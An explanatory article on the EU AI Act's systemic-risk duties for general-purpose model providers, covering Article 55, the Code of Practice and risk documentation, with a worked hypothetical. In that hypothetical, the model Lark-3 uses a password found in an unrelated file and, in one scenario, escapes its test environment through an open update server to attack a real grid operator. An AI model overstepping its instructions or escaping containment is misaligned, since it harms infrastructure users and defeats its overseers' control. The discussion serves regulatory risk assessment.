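# Documenting and correcting the sources of systemic risk from general-purpose AI under EU law

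## What does EU law ask of the makers of the most capable AI models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The requirements depend on the risk of the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, and a longer set of high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and transport safety.

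Chapter V of the Act covers the large models on which many of these applications run. Every company that supplies such a model in the EU must keep certain documents about it. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate what the Act calls systemic risks, including their sources, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

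### Models, providers and the AI Office

A model is a component that becomes an AI system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market.

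That definition contains no number, so the European Commission's guidelines supply one. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. The figure is indicative, so the definition may exclude a narrow model above it or include a versatile one below it. The guidelines are not binding. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

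The provider is the company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A provider can place a model on the market through a programming interface (API), a download, a cloud service or a built-in feature of an app. Purely internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for customers in the EU or affects the rights of people there. A provider can be based anywhere, but one outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market.

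A company that only uses someone else's model is not its provider. A company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, which few modifications currently do.

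The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the providers of these models. National authorities that need a provider's technical documentation for their work can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

### When the stricter duties apply

Whether a model falls under the stricter regime depends on two definitions. The first, in Article 3(64), defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (quoted from artificialintelligenceact.eu). This standard rises as the best models improve.

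Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm, or can reasonably be expected to harm, fundamental rights, public health, safety or security, or society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's maker through the companies that build on the model to their users. On a plain reading, the definition excludes any harm, however serious, that much weaker models could cause just as easily.

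Providers could argue for years about whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so the law also uses a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. That threshold is a hundred times the indicative figure for general-purpose models, and the July 2026 amendments left the presumption in place. Computation is a rough proxy for capability, but a developer must allocate it in advance and can estimate it before training begins.

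The Commission expects providers to make that estimate before they start a large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. They may base it on the model's architecture or on the hardware they use. If they generate synthetic training data and do not make it public, the computation used to generate it also counts. Once the model crosses the threshold, or the provider knows that it will, Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most, so notification may be due before the model is finished.

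The provider can contest the classification by presenting evidence in its notification that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The provider generally cannot rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because in the Commission's view a model with mitigations still presents systemic risk, even if that risk is acceptable. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and contesting the classification does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the duties end only from the date of that decision.

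The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The model's degree of autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive. Without a designation, providers of models below the threshold need not notify the Commission or comply with the safety and security duties.

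### The four duties of Article 55

Article 55(1) adds four duties to those that all providers of general-purpose models have. In substance, a provider must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail or misbehave) in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether these arise while the provider develops the model, when it places the model on the market or when people use it;
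- (c) keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, document them, and report the relevant information without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, against unauthorised access, theft and leaks.

Only point (b) mentions sources, and the phrase "including their sources" applies to both verbs, "assess" and "mitigate". A provider that identifies a possible outcome, such as a wave of automated attacks on hospitals, must therefore also examine what in the model or its surroundings could cause that outcome, and address those causes.

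Yet point (b) does not expressly require providers to write any of this down. The documentation duties appear in point (a) for adversarial testing, in point (c) for incidents, and more generally in Article 53. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to draw up technical documentation covering the training and testing process and the results of evaluation, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from this, but not if their models have systemic risk. Providers also have a practical reason to keep records, because without them even a provider that has assessed the sources of a risk carefully will find it hard to prove that it complied with point (b).

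The rules on correction are similarly split between points (b) and (c). Point (c) contains the words "corrective measures" and by itself requires the provider to track, document and report them. The obligation to reduce a risk comes from the word "mitigate" in point (b), and it applies even if no incident has happened.

The cybersecurity duty in point (d) matters here mainly because a thief who copies a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run the model without the provider's safeguards. The Commission reads points (c) and (d) together, so the duty to report incidents also covers serious security breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control.

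Article 55 does not specify how much evaluation is enough, how much risk is acceptable, or what a provider's records should contain. For most of the companies concerned, the answers are in a separate document.

### The Code of Practice and those who signed it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from 10 July 2025. Independent experts, 13 of them according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), drafted it in a process open to companies, researchers and civil society. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter concerns only those subject to Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers that sign the Safety and Security chapter commit, among other things, to a company-wide Framework for managing systemic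 risk and to a Model Report before each model's release. The Code thus specifies much of the documentation that point (b) leaves undefined.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, which gives it a legal function without making it law. Article 53(4) and, for the four duties above, Article 55(2) allow providers to rely on an approved code until a European harmonised standard exists. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. The Act attaches no such presumption to a code, so adherence is good but not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Commission could still find that a Signatory had breached Article 55.

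Signing still has considerable practical benefits. In its *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the European Commission promises that, for providers that adhere to the Code, it will focus enforcement on monitoring their adherence. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter, and a Signatory may withdraw at any time.

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission does not explain the difference there, except to note that some signatures may take time to appear. The 21 do not include Elon Musk's company xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets its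 transparency and copyright duties. Providers without a systemic-risk model may also sign, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies Article 55 covers.

Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Euronews, the company argued that it would hold back innovation and accused Europe of taking "the wrong path on AI". In July 2026, Meta agreed to sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, as Reinisch (2026) announced on its behalf in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. That signature has no bearing on systemic risk. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories, though this does not prove that they refused to sign.

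Companies that have not signed the Code have the same duties under Article 55 as those that have, but they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", report their measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

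### From which date

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not fine these providers, and the AI Office promised to treat Signatories that had not implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Full enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 111(3), as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows.

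The transition covers more models than it may seem to, because the Commission treats every version a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever its name. If a company released a model in the spring of 2025, trained it further, and launched the result under a new name in late 2026, the 2027 deadline might still apply. The Commission acknowledges this, but chose the rule for legal certainty because it sees no good boundary yet between a minor update and a new model. The drawback is that outsiders often cannot tell from a product's name whether the duties already apply to it, because that may depend on unpublished details of its training.

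### A hypothetical provider

The example of an invented company, Larkfield, shows how these rules fit together. Larkfield is based in Toronto and develops Lark-3, a language model that writes and reviews software, answers questions and drafts documents. Lark-3 is also unusually strong at offensive cyber tasks. Given access to a program, it can find flaws that an attacker could use and write working code to exploit them. Larkfield sells access to the model through a programming interface. Its European customers include software firms and several electricity network operators that use it to check their own code.

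In January 2026, before the pre-training run, Larkfield estimates that training will take 3.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Generating synthetic data that it will not publish will take another 0.5 × 10^25. The total of 4 × 10^25 is four times the threshold. Larkfield now knows that the model will exceed it, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It appoints an authorised representative in Dublin and places Lark-3 on the EU market in September 2026.

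Larkfield is the provider because it developed the model and sells it under its own name, even though its seat is in Canada. It considers contesting the classification because Lark-3 refuses most requests to attack real targets, but this argument would fail, since refusals are a safeguard and the model's underlying cyber skills match those of the best models available. The transition until 2027 does not cover Lark-3, which comes from a new pre-training run and was not on the market before August 2025. All four duties of Article 55 therefore apply, and the Commission can already enforce them. Larkfield has signed all three chapters of the Code and will use the Safety and Security chapter to show that it complies.

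## What is a source of systemic risk, and when is the risk one at Union level?

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level, including their sources". The July 2026 amendments left these words unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows. The Act defines neither "source" nor "at Union level". The Code defines a source and gives a long list of examples. The best guide to the meaning of "at Union level" is how the Act uses the phrase elsewhere.

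### Source, risk, scenario and harm

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines a systemic risk source as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". A source is thus a possible cause, while the harm is the damage itself. A risk, under Article 3(2) of the Act, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A scenario describes one way the risk might materialise, including who uses the model, by what route and against whom.

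Lark-3's ability to write working attack code is a source of systemic risk. The risk is that the model enables large-scale attacks on European infrastructure. In one scenario, a criminal group buys access to the model through a front company and uses it to break into control software that several electricity operators share. The harm would be a power cut and its consequences, such as the death of patients in a hospital without electricity.

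The distinction between sources and risks matters in practice. One source can contribute to several risks, as skill at long-term planning does for both cyber attacks and loss of control over a model. Since a risk usually has several sources, a provider can often reduce it by acting on the one that is easiest to change. For example, it might withdraw the model's access to a tool and leave its skills untouched.

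The Code's vocabulary does not always make clear the difference between a source and a risk. It lists "offensive cyber capabilities" as a source and "cyber offence" as a risk. Another listed source is capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights. This entry identifies the capabilities only by the harm that might follow, so a provider has little to look for.

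### The Code's catalogue of sources

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists 37 potential sources in three groups.

| Group | Entries, in short |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | offensive cyber skills; skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and similar weapons; serious and lasting infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; autonomous operation; adaptive learning of new tasks; long-term planning; reasoning about itself; evasion of human oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automation of AI research; handling of text, images, audio and other modalities; use of tools; control of physical systems |
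| Propensities (10) | misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; harmful use of its own capabilities; hallucination and misinformation; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; lawlessness; power-seeking and resistance to changes of goal; collusion with other AI; poor coordination or conflict with other AI |
| Affordances and other factors (13) | access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; guardrails that attackers can remove; exposure to theft or leaks; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the affected environment; poor explainability; interactions with other AI; inappropriate use |

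A model's capability to reason about itself includes detecting when someone is testing it. A model that detects a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, so this capability can conceal other sources of systemic risk. The capability to automate AI research can create risk before any customer uses the model, because the provider may use the model to build a stronger successor faster than staff can check the work.

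A model's propensities are what it tends to do with its abilities. One is lawlessness, which in the Code means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that would bind a person in a similar position, or to other people's legally protected interests. Another is unreliable performance, which involves no harmful aim. A model that usually repairs network software correctly but occasionally introduces a serious fault can endanger a network that depends on it.

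The last group includes both design choices and facts about the outside world. A provider chooses its release strategy, and if it publishes the model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies. The provider has much less influence over the balance between attackers and defenders, which includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. Where a provider cannot change a source, its duty to mitigate is best read as requiring it to compensate by other means, such as restricting access.

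The appendix describes its entries as "non-exhaustive" and "potential". A provider that discovers a source the Code does not mention must therefore still consider it. Matching an entry does not prove that a model poses a systemic risk, since many models can process images and use tools.

### From possible risks to scenarios

Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out how a Signatory identifies its systemic risks. The Signatory first lists possible risks of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society at large. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes, and harm to the environment, non-human welfare and privacy. The Signatory must take into account general research and forecasts, what it knows about its own and similar models, and relevant information from bodies such as the AI Office and the scientific panel.

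It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, namely the elements of the definition in Article 3(65): specificity to high-impact capabilities, impact on the Union market and spread along the value chain. Six others strengthen the case:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than safeguards can respond;
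- it can trigger other risks or chain reactions;
- its effects are hard or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

On this basis, the Signatory decides which of the risks are systemic. It must also include four specified risks, whatever the outcome of its own analysis:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to develop.
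- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes these four risks as a mandatory minimum. A provider whose model is poor at chemistry must still include the chemical risk, though it may later conclude that the risk is low.

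Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for every identified risk. Their number and level of detail must be appropriate, but the measure prescribes no specific number or format. The choice of scenario affects how severely a model is tested, because the Code requires evaluators to be at least as skilled as the attackers in the scenario. A provider that imagines only amateurs will test its model less severely than one that imagines a professional team.

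### Risks specific to the most advanced models

The hardest requirement to apply is that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three interpretations. The first applies the requirement to whole categories of risk, such as help with cyber attacks. Very little qualifies on this reading, because older models offer such help too. The second applies it to the level of risk, so a risk qualifies when the most advanced models make harm significantly more likely or more severe than weaker models do. The third requires only that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even if many other models share it. Ordinary text generation could then count, and large-scale discrimination and false information might qualify as well.

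Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition but conclude that the level of risk is decisive under the present law. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. Their conclusion is persuasive, but it awkwardly means that a risk can be high in absolute terms and still fall outside the definition because older models pose it equally. A model's risk can also stop being systemic when better models appear, even if the model and its use have not changed.

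In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They urged the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

### Three readings of "at Union level"

The phrase "at Union level" could refer to the scale of an effect, the place where it occurs or the level of government that regulates it. Suppose a model could help someone disable software that only one small Estonian water utility uses. This risk probably doesn't qualify if the phrase refers to scale, but it does if the phrase refers to place, since Estonia is in the EU. If the phrase refers to the level of regulation, it doesn't affect whether the risk qualifies.

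EU law often uses the phrase "at Union level" to describe regulation. Under the treaty principle of subsidiarity, for example, the Union acts where it can achieve an objective better "at Union level" than the member states can. This reading would suit Chapter V, which the Commission enforces. A provider would then have to carry out one assessment for the whole Union instead of 27 national ones.

That reading works less well in other articles. Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level. Article 90 lets the scientific panel alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. In both articles, "at Union level" describes the risk itself. Article 56, on the content of codes of practice, and Article 92, on the AI Office's power to investigate systemic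 risks, fit either reading. If the phrase has one meaning throughout, it most likely describes the risk.

The definition in Article 3(65) supports reading "at Union level" as a matter of both scale and place. The impact must be significant, capable of spreading at scale, and felt on the Union market. On that reading, the phrase adds little to the word "systemic" in Article 55. It matters more in Article 90, which mentions a risk at Union level without calling it systemic. The effect need not reach every member state, since Recital 110 includes chain reactions that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community.

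The meaning of "Union market" is open to dispute. If the term covers only commercial interests, it is hard to apply to discrimination and misinformation, whose economic effects are often indirect. Hacker and colleagues favour a wider meaning, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes the market possible, but concede that the wording is inconclusive.

Such uncertainty is common in Chapter V. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), general editor Christoph Winter writes that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Until the Court of Justice rules, a cautious provider would treat a risk as one at Union level if its effects could be significant for the EU, wherever the cause lies.

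### Models used in-house and incidents abroad

A company's internal use of a model can count as a source of systemic risk. Article 55(1)(b), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The Code's glossary specifies that use includes use by the Signatory itself. It also normally counts all versions of a model that together create the risk, including the most advanced version and those with few or no safeguards. A provider therefore cannot assess only the restricted version it sells and ignore an unrestricted one on its own servers.

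Using a model purely internally counts as placing it on the market only in limited cases. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal research and markets no version of it may therefore have no duty under Article 55, even if the model could escape and cause damage in Europe.

An incident outside the EU is first of all evidence of what a model could do inside it. Measure 2.1 requires Signatories to consider serious incidents and near misses, including those that involve similar models, with no geographical limit. If criminals use a model to shut down a port in Brazil, the provider learns that the model has capabilities that would work equally well in Rotterdam. A risk whose effects could never reach the Union market would fall outside the definition, but few serious cyber risks are limited in this way.

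### Does the category create more uncertainty than it removes?

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes uncertainty about general-purpose AI models a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against past models, and neither that standard nor the computation threshold specifies which harms a provider should prevent. The paper draws a parallel with EU rules on fishing nets, which were meant to spare small fish. Experts later questioned the science behind those rules because removing large fish had weakened the genetic stock.

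He also objects that lawmakers have left the definition of the risk largely to the companies that create it, and that these companies will tend to favour risks they can quantify. Finally, he criticises the separation of models from systems, because a company can build a chatbot on a model with systemic risk and have few duties of its own, even though the risk reaches the public through the chatbot.

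Carey's article discusses a draft of the Code, and the final text answers part of his criticism. Independent experts drafted the Code, and it names 37 possible sources of systemic risk and four risks that Signatories must treat as systemic. His objection about delegation still applies to all other risks, since the Signatory compiles the list, analyses each entry and decides which risks are systemic. On models and systems, the Code requires providers to consider foreseeable system designs and the software around the model, but they often have incomplete knowledge of their customers' products. Carey acknowledges that heavier duties for those customers could overburden small firms and scatter responsibility.

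A closed list of risks would give providers more certainty, but it would soon be out of date. The open category at least requires a provider to make a judgement, which the AI Office can examine if the provider has written down its reasons.

### Fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues find the final Code weak on fundamental rights. Rights are one of the five types of risk, but they hardly appear among the four specified risks, except in connection with harmful manipulation. A provider must therefore consider discrimination when it compiles its list of risks, but it may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will give such risks much attention. Carey made a similar complaint about a draft that listed risks to rights only for "potential consideration". The final Code is stricter, because Signatories must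 draw on all five types.

One reply is that the Act's specificity requirement excludes much of this harm from the definition of systemic risk. A company can build a biased recruitment tool on a model far below the threshold, and the Act's rules on high-risk systems already deal with such tools. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on fundamental rights.

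This reply is only partly convincing. Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among the dangers of general-purpose models, so lawmakers considered them relevant. Hacker and colleagues also point to Grok, xAI's model, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on the platform X, and argue that neither law alone deals adequately with such combinations of model and platform. Some threats to rights do grow with capability. For example, a model that could read and cross-reference millions of private messages would make mass surveillance much cheaper than weaker models can. A provider would struggle to justify leaving such a risk off its list.

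### A biological model outside the rules

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes a dangerous capability in a model that the rules may not cover. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier.

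A model must be general-purpose before it can count as one with systemic risk, and ESM3 may not qualify. It works with proteins, not human language, so it does not produce the kinds of output that the Commission's guidelines use to identify general-purpose models. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models outside the definition. Yet Annex XIII of the Act, which guides the designation of models with systemic risk, expressly mentions biological sequences.

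The computation figure also needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, which anyone can download, but they also state that it has 1.4 billion parameters and that training used 771 billion tokens (small units of data). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, well below the guidelines' figure of 10^23. The published number fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better, which users can reach only through a filtered interface. The open version may therefore fail both parts of the Commission's test.

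The amount of danger ESM3 adds is also uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. They still propose that the Commission either read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines. Amending the Act to allow designation of narrower models would be more robust but slower.

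The Code covers part of this gap indirectly. Its catalogue includes access to tools, including other AI models. If a general-purpose model with systemic risk can operate ESM3, the provider of that model must consider what the two can do together, even though ESM3's developer may have no such duty.

### AI agents

AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, depend heavily on their tools and surroundings. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, several entries in the catalogue closely match the problems of agents, including adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems. But some risks arise only once a customer has built the model into a particular agent with particular tools, and no model provider can foresee them all.

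In one of their examples, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums are trivial, but the change of surroundings evidently mattered. The Code requires Signatories to test models with the tools and integrations that they plan or consider, or that they know from similar models. For combinations nobody expected, Signatories depend on monitoring after release, and they must use the results when they next identify risks.

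### Lark-3's cyber risk, taken apart

Cyber offence is a specified risk, so Larkfield must include it. In the summer of 2026, before the model's release, its safety team looks for the sources and finds four:

- **Capability:** Lark-3 discovers unknown flaws in industrial control software and writes code that exploits them.
- **Propensity:** when the permitted route to a goal fails, the model sometimes exceeds its instructions. In one test, it used a password that it had found in an unrelated file.
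- **Tool access:** with a command line and a network connection, it can run the code that it writes.
- **Weak containment:** Larkfield's test environment in Toronto should have no link to the internet, but a server for software updates has left one open.

The team writes two scenarios. In one, criminals buy access to Lark-3 and use it against European electricity operators. In the other, Lark-3 fails to complete a security exercise, escapes the test environment through the update server and attacks a real operator's system that resembles the exercise's target.

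| Source | Criminals misuse the model | The model leaves the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Necessary | Necessary |
| Propensity | Unnecessary, since the criminals supply the intent | Necessary |
| Tool access | Useful, though criminals can run the code themselves | Necessary |
| Weak containment | Unnecessary | Necessary |

Closing the open link would block the escape but would not stop the criminals. Training the model to respect its instructions would not stop them either, because their instructions are the problem. Without its cyber skills, Lark-3 would be of little use in either attack, but those skills alone do not explain how a test in Toronto could reach a European power grid. Larkfield's previous model, Lark-2, ran in the same environment for a year with the link open. Lark-2 could not exploit the flaws that Lark-3 finds, so the link became a source of systemic risk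 only when Larkfield ran a more capable model there.

The risk is also specific to advanced capabilities, since the newer model makes a successful attack much more likely than Lark-2 does. The escape would begin in Canada during development, but operators in several member states use the vulnerable software, and a failure in one network could spread to others. Larkfield therefore treats the risk as one at Union level and links each of the four sources to the scenarios that depend on it.

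## What must a provider write down about each source?

Larkfield's safety team now has a list of four sources and the scenarios that depend on them. The company does not have to keep that list as a separate document. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, calls for four layers of documentation, and information about a single source can appear in all of them.

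| Layer | What it covers | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (Measure 1.1) | The company's methods for all its models | AI Office | Within five business days of internal approval |
| Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.5) | One model, or several that make sense only together | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Additional records (Measure 10.1) | Technical detail and key decisions | AI Office | On request |
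| Public summary (Measure 10.2) | Shortened Framework and Model Report | Anyone | No fixed date, and only where necessary |

### The Framework

A Signatory must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. Larkfield's two-week notification period began in January 2026, so it must approve its Framework by mid-March at the latest, about six months before the release.

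The Framework contains a high-level description of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk. It must also set out:

- at which points in a model's life the company runs quick additional tests, and why;
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers;
- which safeguards it would need at each tier;
- when it expects to have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far;
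- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed;
- who is responsible for managing systemic risk, and how the company updates the Framework.

Here the company describes sources of risk mainly by setting thresholds. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also take propensities into account, so the company explains, for example, what safeguards a given level of cyber skill would require. The forecast covers a source of risk that does not exist yet. It can be a time range or a probability distribution, but the company must give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

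### The model and the reasons for releasing it

In the Model Report, the Signatory applies these methods to a particular model. It first describes the model's architecture, training method and data, capabilities, propensities and affordances, and explains how these differ from those of its other models on the market. It also lists the versions it sells or uses itself, with their different safeguards and risks, and describes how people use the model, including any use to develop, supervise or evaluate other models.

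The report must also specify how the company wants the model to behave: the principles it should follow, which instructions take priority, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything). The AI Office can then compare the intended behaviour with what the model did in tests, which helps it judge the model's propensities.

Under Measure 7.2, the Signatory must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders had a say. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If Larkfield considers Lark-3's cyber skills acceptable because only vetted customers can use them fully, those conditions include the vetting failing and someone stealing the model's parameters. A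 company that has written these conditions down before release will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have foreseen them.

The part of the Code on Model Reports never uses the term "systemic risk source". Measure 2.1 requires Signatories to analyse sources when they look for risks beyond the four the Code specifies, and the report must describe that process. The Code contains no equally direct instruction for the four specified risks, such as cyber offence. Read literally, the Code could allow a Signatory to submit a report on cyber offence without listing sources. The Signatory would then have to prove in some other way that it had met Article 55(1)(b), which covers the sources of every systemic risk.

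### Evidence for each risk

Under Measure 7.3, the Signatory must document the results of its risk modelling, which traces the routes from the model to a possible harm. Most of the information about sources belongs in these results, because a route shows which capability, tool or weakness the harm depends on. The Signatory must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how customers will use the model and build it into their own systems.

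The provider must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The AI Office can learn very little from a label without a defined scale, so the reasons behind the estimate matter more than the estimate itself.

The report must contain all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the Signatory describes the tasks, the scoring and how it got the model to perform at its best. It compares the scores with human performance where possible, and across model versions and test settings. Requiring all relevant results should prevent a Signatory from reporting only the reassuring ones, although the Signatory itself decides at first which results are relevant.

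The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs with each relevant evaluation. These samples show the AI Office what a "pass" or a "refusal" looked like, but they are likely to miss rare behaviour. If Lark-3 used the password from the unrelated file in one of 200 test runs, five random samples would have a 2.5% chance of including that run. The Code therefore also requires the provider to include any record of a run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

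The Signatory must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited". Elicitation is technical work to bring out everything a model can do, for example with more computing power, better tools, carefully written prompts or further training. The comparison shows how much the safety case depends on the safeguards. Filters matter little if the model fails most attack tasks even after experts have fully elicited it, but if it succeeds at most of them, the case for release depends on how well the filters work.

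### Safeguards, outside testers and plans

The Signatory describes what each safeguard against misuse or unwanted behaviour does, why it is robust enough, and what its limits are. The Code's example of a limit is that training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to detect. Such training acts on one source of risk, the model's propensity for that behaviour, but may worsen another, the difficulty of overseeing the model.

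For security, the company states in the report which attackers it wants to keep out and how its measures do this. If it has replaced a measure listed in the Code, it must justify the substitute.

Measure 7.4 also requires the Signatory to include any available reports from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators and reviewers keep control over publishing their findings, and including a report does not mean the Signatory endorses it. The Signatory must explain why it chose its evaluators or, if it used none, why the Code permitted that. It must also describe the access and resources the evaluators had. Readers need these details to interpret a good result, since a tester with two days and a filtered version of the model can easily miss a dangerous capability.

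The report also covers the next six months. The Signatory outlines the techniques and resources it intends to use to develop the model further, how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and what new safeguards it plans. Recital (d) of the Code states that such plans may change.

Finally, under Measure 7.5, the Signatory reports anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient architecture or written reasoning that people can no longer follow easily. In the second case, reading a model's reasoning may stop working as a way to monitor it, perhaps for other companies' models too.

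### Records for the AI Office and a summary for the public

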